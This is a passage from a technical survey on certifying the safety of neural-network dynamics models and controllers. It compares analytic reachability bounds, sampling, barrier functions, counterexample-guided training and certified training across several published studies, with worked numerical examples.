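A network with two hidden layers of 128 tanh units learned the change in position and velocity over one step. After 10,000 training steps, its squared error on validation data was about $10^{-7}$, so the reachable sets of the linear system could serve as the true ones. Lew and Pavone drew 100 ellipsoidal initial sets, each with a fixed control sequence, and ran the system for 10 steps. They then computed the share of each true set's volume that the sampled hull covered.

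Both robUP! and randUP covered a larger share when only positions counted, which is the relevant case for avoiding obstacles. The adversarial method, robUP!, covered more than randUP, which samples randomly, but it took 648 milliseconds for 1,000 samples, compared with 9 milliseconds for randUP. Random sampling could process 10,000 samples in 120 milliseconds, so at equal running time it would get roughly fifty times as many samples as the adversarial method.

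Both methods' coverage drops over time, which is surprising for this system. A linear map multiplies the volumes of the sampled hull and the true set by the same factor, so their ratio should stay constant. The decline probably comes from the network's small errors. The true set becomes long and thin as the system runs, so even a slight error can affect its volume.

For the analytic bound, Lew and Pavone used the ellipsoidal method of Koller and colleagues. Even with the true Lipschitz constants, it was too conservative for longer horizons. They attribute this to enclosing boxes in ellipsoids, loosely bounding sums of ellipsoids, and losing correlations over time.

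Working through the recursion for this system shows how fast the bound grows. The initial uncertainty in each position is ±0.1. At each step, the method keeps the old width and adds about twice as much again, so the width roughly triples:

| Step | True position uncertainty | Ellipsoid's position uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.11 | ±0.30 |
| 5 | ±0.24 | ±24 |
| 10 | ±0.46 | ±5,900 |

Much of this growth comes from how Lew and Pavone divided the dynamics. They used $x_{k+1} = x_k$ as the known prior model and left the effect of velocity on position to the learned part. The correct Lipschitz constant for that part is 1, but the constant does not reflect that only velocity changes the position, so the method lets uncertainty in position add to itself at every step. If the prior model had included the velocity term, the ellipsoid would have been almost exact. The experiment also used fixed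 control inputs, so the method could not benefit from feedback.

The result is evidence against using a Lipschitz constant for dynamics that an engineer already knows. It does not cover newer analytic methods, several of which preserve the correlations that these ellipsoids lose. Newer comparisons still show large gaps on some networks. In the 2025 engine study by Tsujio and colleagues, the gap was far larger for a ReLU network than for a polynomial network of the same shape. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the choice of verifier, and training can reduce the gap further.

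### A learned tube slightly below the analytic one

A network can also learn the error bound itself. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, trained a network to predict how wide the tube around a planned trajectory must be at the next step, given its current width. If the true deviation is $y$ and the predicted width is $r$, the training loss is

$$\begin{cases} \alpha\,|y - r| & \text{if } y > r, \\ (1-\alpha)\,|y - r| & \text{if } y \le r. \end{cases}$$

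With $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss penalizes a tube that is too narrow 19 times as much as one that is too wide by the same amount. The loss is smallest when 95% of deviations fall inside the tube.

Fan and colleagues compared learned bounds with an analytic bound on a simulated system with six states, a tracking controller and Gaussian noise. For the analytic bound, they found the level $W$ that the noise stays within 95% of the time, then assumed noise of size $W$ in the worst direction at every step. The learned bounds tended to be slightly narrower. Fan and colleagues say this is because the training data rarely contained worst-case noise sequences.

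The running example supports that explanation and suggests another. With $a = 0.95$ and uniform disturbances, 95% of disturbances have a size of at most 0.095. Applying 0.095 at every step gives an analytic bound of 1.461 at step 14. A perfectly trained network that predicts the one-step 95% limit would give a slightly lower value. At the upper edge of the tube, only large positive disturbances can push the state out, so 95% of next states lie below $0.95x + 0.09$. Repeating this limit for 14 steps gives 1.410. Fewer than one run in 100 million reaches a state of 1.4 by step 14, so in practice the network would have to extrapolate and would also have training error.

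Neither number is the 95% limit on the state at step 14, which is only about 0.75. A learned bound below the analytic one therefore does not prove that the learned bound fails more than 5% of the time. To measure the failure rate, Fan and colleagues counted how often new trajectories left the tube. With an extra term for uncertainty in regions with little data, the failure rates were close to the intended ones. But those trajectories had random noise, like the training data, so the test does not show that the tube would hold against an opponent who chooses the disturbances.

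### A probability bound compared with simulated failures

A simulated violation frequency is itself uncertain, which complicates comparing it with a bound on the probability of violation. Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, studied a nonlinear system with two states that the controller could not measure directly. They used 2,000 noisy input-output measurements to draw 200 scenarios, each a possible combination of model parameters, current state and future noise. An optimiser then looked for a 40-step control sequence that satisfied the constraints in all 200.

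The probability of violation on the real system was bounded by removing scenarios one at a time and checking whether the solution changed. The fewer scenarios the solution depends on, the stronger the guarantee. In one run, the solution depended on seven scenarios, which gave an upper bound of 10.22% on the probability of violation, with 99% confidence.

Lefringhausen and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with new training data, and the optimiser succeeded in 81 runs. The average bound on the probability of violation was 11.02%. When they applied each control sequence once to the simulated true system, four of the 81 (4.94%) violated the constraints. They concluded that the guarantee appears slightly weaker than the actual robustness.

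Four failures are too few to measure that difference well. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 12%, which includes the average bound. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the bound averages over all systems consistent with the data, while the simulations used a single true system. Running each control sequence many times with fresh noise would measure its failure rate on that system much more precisely.

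Part of any real gap comes from the number of scenarios. Even a finished controller that passed 200 fresh scenarios without a violation would only get a 2.3% upper bound on its violation probability at 99% confidence. More scenarios can tighten the guarantee, but computing it already took more than four hours per run on one processor core, compared with six minutes to find the control sequence.

### Results on the running example

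The running example is easy for both analytic bounds and adversarial search because its worst case has every uncertain quantity at its upper limit. Interval arithmetic and gradient ascent therefore reach exactly the same value, which rarely happens for a neural network. Every row of the table assumes $a \in [0.85, 0.95]$, and all but the last also assume $|w_k| \le 0.1$. A dash means the method does not produce that kind of result.

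| Method | Steps proved safe | Largest violation found within 14 steps | Work | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error growth, constant error limit | 10 | – | One simulation and a formula | State stays where the limit is valid |
| Error growth, error proportional to the state | 13 | – | One simulation and a recursion | None |
| Interval arithmetic | 13 | – | One multiplication and one addition per step | None; $a$ may even change |
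| Symbolic linear bounds | 13 | – | One backward pass per step | None |
| Grid of simulations | 13 | – | About $10^{29}$ simulations | Known limit on changes between grid points |
| Random sampling | – | None; best value about −0.4 | A million simulations | None |
| Gradient ascent on the violation itself | – | None; stuck at −0.5 | One gradient | Differentiable model, midpoint start |
| Gradient ascent on the final state | – | +0.0123 | Three gradient steps | Differentiable model, suitable start |
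| Branch and bound with interval arithmetic and gradient ascent | 13 | +0.0123 | No splits needed | Differentiable model, suitable start |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Probability of violation at most 0.0014 over 14 steps | – | One formula | Independent disturbances with mean zero |
| Steep barrier function | Probability of violation at most $2 \times 10^{-10}$ over 14 steps | – | One formula, once a barrier is chosen | Independent, uniform disturbances |
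| Structured singular value | None; proves stability until the range of $a$ doubles | – | One formula | Fixed $a$, no disturbances |

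## Controllers and certificates trained to be verifiable

The methods so far are meant to tighten the bound or improve the search while leaving the learned dynamical model and its controller unchanged. An engineer who controls the training can also change the networks so that the same verifier gives a tighter bound.

### Safe in tests but not certified

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, measured how far test results and certificates can differ. They trained controllers with six existing safe reinforcement learning methods, using ReLU networks to model the vehicles' dynamics. In one task, a drone has to fly among five moving obstacles. In tests from ten million sampled starting states, each of the six controllers was safe more than 99% of the time over 500 steps. But α,β-CROWN could certify none of them for more than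 eight steps across the whole starting region. For five of the six, it certified less than 0.1% of the region for 50 steps.

Some of these failures to certify are correct. A sound verifier has to reject a controller that crashes from one starting state in a thousand. In a lane-following task, the six controllers scored 99.9% in tests. Wu and colleagues rounded their percentages down, so a score of 99.9% means at least one violation. The verifier certified between 88.5% and 99.8% of the starting region for 80 steps.

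Real violations cannot explain the drone's results, where almost nothing was certified although more than 99% of tests were safe. The main cause there must be loose bounds, which ordinary training does nothing to prevent. Suppose a model has learned

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k),$$

where the last two terms come from separate units that happen to have the same input weights. They cancel, so the model's predictions are those of $0.9x$. But CROWN relaxes each unit separately. For $x$ between −1 and 1, it replaces the first unit with its upper line, $(x+1)/2$, and the second with a lower line, $\alpha x$. Even the best slope, $\alpha = 0.725$, gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 0.9. If the verifier propagates boxes one step at a time, the certified range after ten steps is ±1,024 and the true range is ±0.35.

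This network scores the same on every measure of prediction error or reward as one without the two extra units. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but units that partly cancel have a similar effect.

### Deterministic barrier functions

Like its stochastic counterpart, a deterministic barrier function reduces a long horizon to a condition on a single step. The function $B$ needs three properties:

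- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every initial state;
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state;
- if $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(f(x, \pi(x), \theta, w)) \ge 0$ for every allowed $\theta$ and $w$.

The sign convention is the reverse of the one used for stochastic barriers, so high values of $B$ are safe. A trajectory starts with $B \ge 0$, and the last property keeps $B \ge 0$ at every later step, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. The set $C$ of states with $B \ge 0$ is called invariant because no trajectory that starts in it can leave.

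A barrier proves safety at every future step, so one may not exist even when a bound proves safety for $N$ steps. With the limit $|x| \le 1.5$, the running example is safe for 13 steps but can violate the limit at step 14, so it has no barrier. If the limit were 2, $B(x) = 2 - |x|$ would be a barrier, since $0.95 \cdot 2 + 0.1 = 2$.

A control barrier function requires only that, at every state in $C$, some allowed control input keeps $B$ from becoming negative, rather than requiring this of a fixed controller. Suppose the running example had an additional input of size up to 0.025. Pushing towards zero at the edge of the permitted region would give at most $0.95 \cdot 1.5 + 0.1 - 0.025 = 1.5$, so the original limit would hold forever.

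A barrier that depends only on $x$ allows $\theta$ to change between steps, as a dynamic programming table does. No bounded set is then invariant in the earlier example, $x_{k+1} = \theta - x_k$ with $\theta$ in $[0, 1]$. A barrier that also depends on $\theta$ can keep it fixed. The function $B(x, \theta) = \min(x, \theta - x)$ has the same value after every step, which proves that a state starting at 0 stays between 0 and $\theta$.

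In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate at which $B$ changes. For dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, every state in $C$ must satisfy

$$\nabla B(x)\, f(x) + \max_u \nabla B(x)\, g(x)\, u + \alpha B(x) \ge 0,$$

with a chosen constant $\alpha > 0$. The first two terms are the rate of change of $B$ under the best control input. $B$ can fall, but no faster than $\alpha B$, so it stays at or above $B(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative. If the verifier checks this condition only on a bounded domain, $B$ also has to be negative along the domain's edge. Otherwise a trajectory could leave the domain, and the proof would no longer apply.

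### The counterexample loop

Finding a barrier function by hand is difficult for most nonlinear systems, so engineers often train a neural network to act as one. The training loss penalises each sampled state at which the network breaks one of the three properties. A network with no penalty at any sample may still break a property between samples. Engineers therefore use a loop like the learner and certifier of Abate and colleagues, with a quick search between the two. After each round of training, they use random samples or gradient ascent to search for states that break a property, and add any they find to the training samples. When the search finds none, they run a sound verifier. They also add any counterexample from the verifier to the training samples, and the loop ends when the verifier proves every property.

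Search usually takes much less computation than a proof, so it makes sense to use it for most checks during training. But a search that finds no violation is not enough to end the training loop, because it puts no upper limit on the violation. Finding nothing is even less informative after retraining, which removes the violations that the search can find and may leave the rest. Suppose a candidate breaks a property in 20 small regions and the search finds 19 of them. After retraining on those 19, the same search may find nothing, although the region it missed is still there.

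Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, give running times for such a loop. They trained a network to replace the table used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The exact value function satisfies a partial differential equation, and the training loss measures how far the network is from satisfying it. If this error is at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere, and the network is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the correct value at the final time $T$, then at any earlier time $t$ its value is within

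$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 (T - t)$$

of the true one. Adding that margin to the computed reachable set gives a set that certainly contains the true one. The proof depends on the largest error, so Solanki and colleagues included the largest error in each batch in the loss, as well as the mean.

Their network had one hidden layer of 16 units, and the system was a double integrator with position and velocity as its states. After training, they used dReal to try to prove a limit $\varepsilon$ on the total error over one second, then tried to lower the limit by 10% at a time. When dReal found a counterexample, they drew 10% of the new training samples near it.

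| Error limit $\varepsilon$ | Training before the check | dReal's running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.270 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.219 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not bring even the sampled error below the last limit, so the loop ended with a limit of 0.243. Finding a counterexample took at most four minutes, while the proofs took between 23 and 92 minutes. Each successful tightening doubled the proof time. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so its counterexamples can be spurious, but its proofs are exact. A spurious counterexample therefore wastes some training time but does not make the final certificate unsound.

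### Verifying neural barrier functions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces dReal with linear bounds in the last step of the loop. For a discrete-time model, ordinary CROWN could do this, since $B(f(x))$ is one network applied to the output of another. The continuous-time condition is harder because it contains the gradient of $B$.

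By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, each containing the slopes of that layer's units. The slope of a tanh unit varies with its input, so the verifier has to bound a product of uncertain matrices. Vertovec and colleagues enclose each slope between two linear functions and use McCormick envelopes to bound the products. They enclose the equations of motion in first-order Taylor models, then bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics in the same way. This gives a linear lower bound on the whole barrier condition in one small region of the state space.

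A region passes if this lower bound is never negative there, or if the region lies entirely outside $C$. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, the candidate is invalid, and the violating state can go back into training. Otherwise the method splits the region along its longest edge. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three).

Vertovec and colleagues tested six networks with tanh units on systems with two to four states, using a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

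| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

Running time depends more on the system and the shape of the barrier than on the size of the network. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with about one millisecond for most of the smaller ones, but the number of regions varied by a factor of 2,000 among networks of the same size. All six systems have known equations, but the method also accepts neural network dynamics, using linear bounds from CROWN.

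Most of the splitting took place where $B$ or the barrier condition was close to zero. This creates a trade-off between a large safe region and an easy proof. The edge of the largest possible invariant set usually contains states where even the best control input only just keeps the system inside. The condition is exactly zero at these states, so any looseness in the bound makes the proof fail. A barrier that is easy to verify keeps some distance from that edge and therefore rejects some safe states.

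### Adding the certified set to the training loss

In the counterexample loop, the verifier returns individual states, whereas certified training uses the verifier's bounds. CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so a program can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights and reduce them by gradient descent.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, train a model by minimising

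$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \log\Big(1 + \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \text{width}_{t,j}\Big),$$

averaged over the training trajectories. The first term is the prediction error over several steps. In the second, $\text{width}_{t,j}$ is the width of the certified set at step $t$ in state variable $j$. The logarithm prevents a few enormous sets from dominating the gradient. Training starts with one-step predictions and a large initial uncertainty, then gradually lengthens the horizon and reduces the uncertainty. For controllers, a tracking error replaces the prediction error.

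The effect appears in the model with two cancelling units. If $c$ replaces the weight 4, CROWN's best range for $x$ between −1 and 1 is $\pm c/2$ for $c \ge 1.8$. Training can lower both weights together until the range reaches ±0.9, which is exact. The predictions stay the same, so in this case the tighter certificate does not reduce accuracy.

The penalty can also distort the model, because a model that shrinks differences between states has smaller reachable sets. Suppose the true dynamics are $0.9x$, the model is $mx$, and the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With a one-step horizon and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is smallest at $m = 0.78$. The certified set is tight for the model but too small for the real system, so the engineer needs a larger one-step error bound $\varepsilon$ to cover the difference. Chou and colleagues had earlier encountered a more extreme version of this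 problem, when training a model together with its contraction metric made the model highly inaccurate.

#### Results on a pushing task and a quadrotor

Shen and Chou tested certified training on two tasks. In the first, which has five state variables, a robot uses a cylindrical rod to push a T-shaped block to a goal. The second uses a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a planning model that predicts only the three position coordinates. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, except for the pushing task's planning model, which has three of 96.

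They compared certified and ordinary training on 1,000 random initial sets. Certified training produced substantially smaller certified sets, with what they call "slight degradation" in prediction and tracking. To judge how loose the certified sets still were, they simulated 64 trajectories from each initial set and measured the volume of the smallest box around them at every step. The certified volumes were much closer to these sampled volumes with certified training than with ordinary training.

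Part of the remaining gap exists because the sampled volume is too small. A box around 64 random points covers on average about 86% of a five-dimensional starting box and 69% of a 12-dimensional one. Shen and Chou also simulated the true dynamics, while a learned model's certified set encloses the states of that model. For learned dynamics, the gap therefore reflects both model error and looseness in the certified set.

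Over longer horizons, the quadrotor results depended on what was being certified. The table gives the median ratio of certified volume to the volume found by dense sampling, with the horizon relative to the one in the first comparison.

| Certified system | Original horizon | 3 times longer | 5 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planning model | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Neural controller | 1.86 | 3.83 | 18.6 |
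| Neural controller, initial set split into 8 parts | 1.92 | 3.83 | 6.24 |

For the three-dimensional planning model, a ratio of 1.89 means that the sides of the certified box are about 24% too long. Certified training reduced the growth of the neural controller's certified sets but did not stop it. The sets became infinite for 42% of the controller's trajectories without splitting and 24% with splitting. The median excludes these trajectories, which makes the controller's results look better than they are.

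The planner also uses the certified sets when it compares possible actions. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often with certified models than an ordinary planner did with ordinary models, especially on the quadrotor. With small disturbances or none, the two performed similarly. On a real robot arm, the planner ran about ten times per second.

Training and planning need thousands of certified sets, so speed matters. On a randomly initialised network, Shen and Chou's tool was about 100 times faster over ten steps than CROWN applied to all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger.

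### Reinforcement learning with a verified horizon

Wu and colleagues add the verifier's bound to a reinforcement learning loss. Unlike Shen and Chou, they penalise a certified set only where it overlaps a forbidden region. If an obstacle lies between $a$ and $b$ and the certified range is $[\ell, u]$, the penalty is

$$\max(u - a,\, 0)\cdot\max(b - \ell,\, 0).$$

The penalty is positive only when the two intervals overlap. For an obstacle between 2 and 3 and a certified range from 0 to 2.3, it is $0.3 \cdot 3 = 0.9$, and it falls to zero when the upper end of the range drops to 2. The penalty therefore does not favor small certified sets in open space, but it makes the training specific to one arrangement of obstacles.

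Aiming for 50 certified steps from the start would fail because the first bounds would be too loose to give useful gradients. The method therefore follows a curriculum:

1. Start from a controller trained by an existing method, and divide the initial region into a grid of boxes.
2. For step $k$, compute a certified set for each box and train on the boxes whose sets overlap a forbidden region.
3. Store the boxes that come close to a violation at that step, and keep training on them in later phases.
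4. Move on to step $k+1$ when every box passes or the attempts run out.

Storing boxes matters because a controller could otherwise improve at step 40 by becoming unsafe at step 12.

Differentiating a bound through 50 copies of the model and controller would also need too much memory. Wu and colleagues instead compute the set at an intermediate step, enclose it in a box, and differentiate only through the steps after it. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25. The extra boxes loosen the bound, but training can offset this by changing the controller to keep the boxes small.

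If parts of the initial region still fail after the curriculum, the method groups them by the constraint they violate and trains a separate controller for each group. At the start of a run, the system selects the controller certified for its initial state. A single controller covered 97% to 99% of the initial region for the car avoiding obstacles and the two-dimensional drone, but only 75% for the three-dimensional drone. With several controllers, the method certified the entire region.

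| Task | States | Units per layer in the dynamics network | Certified steps: new method / best baseline | Reward: new method / baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 / 8 | 214 / 326–383 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 10 | 50 / 13 | 401 / 287–393 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 / 14 | 401 / 339–411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 / 8 | 364 / 362–374 |
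| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16 | 15 / 4 | 122 / 79–145 |

In ten million tests per task, the new controllers never violated a constraint during the full 500 steps, which none of the baselines achieved. These tests provide only statistical evidence of safety beyond the certified horizon.

### What verifiability costs

The certified controller's performance relative to the baselines varied widely between tasks. In lane following, it earned 34% to 44% less reward than the baselines. It earned more than any baseline for the car avoiding obstacles, and came within 3% of the best baseline for the two-dimensional drone. Wu and colleagues count only lane following as a significant loss, but the controller also earned 16% less than the best baseline for the three-dimensional drone. That baseline violated a constraint in nearly 12% of its tests, so few engineers would choose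 it for the extra reward.

The short horizon is a more serious limitation. The drones' steps last 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of a ten-second episode and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is clearly weaker than the one an invariant set provides. They chose it because methods based on invariance have struggled with all but the simplest dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues' barriers hold for all time, but their test systems have at most four state variables, compared with 12 for the largest drone.

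The dynamics networks in the drone experiments have only two layers of 6 to 16 units. The certificates treat these networks as the true dynamics, so applying the result to a real drone requires a bound on their one-step error. A larger network could reduce that error but would loosen the certified sets. Shen and Chou's models are several times wider, and certified training seems to have made that size manageable. They also state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding a calibrated error bound to the sets.

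These drawbacks are easiest to justify for a system with few states and a short critical manoeuvre, where a small network is accurate enough and a single violation would have serious consequences. When the task needs a large network, neither certified training nor a better verifier is currently enough to certify that network directly.

### A small verified controller around a large planner

Nath and colleagues train a single small controller to follow paths from a large motion planner, and verify only the controller. These planners generate paths from inputs such as images or text and often have millions of parameters, whereas network verifiers can handle controllers with a few hundred units. The trained controller has at most 100 units, and its input is the difference between the current state and the next few points on the path.

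The method fixes one path from the planner as a list of numbers, so the verifier does not have to analyze the planner itself. The verifier propagates a box of initial states and all allowed disturbances through the closed loop of vehicle and controller. If every resulting set is safe and the last one lies inside the goal region, the path is certified. A bad path fails this check, so it cannot cause a crash. The controller corrects for paths that the vehicle cannot follow exactly, provided the tracking error stays small enough.

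Nath and colleagues sample many paths in advance and keep the certified ones in a library, because a single certified path would lose the variety that makes a large planner useful. They then choose among the certified paths in a way that imitates the planner's own distribution. The same small controller follows every path without retraining. They applied the method to ground robots and a 12-state quadcopter, using several kinds of planner, and also to learned dynamics.

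The guarantee covers only the stored paths and the initial states around them. If an obstacle moves or the vehicle starts somewhere else, the system needs a new certificate before it can act. Shen and Chou's planner can compute certified sets for new plans during operation, but it treats an unsafe set as a penalty that other goals can outweigh. To obtain a guarantee, an engineer would have to reject every plan with an unsafe set and keep a certified fallback for when no plan passes.
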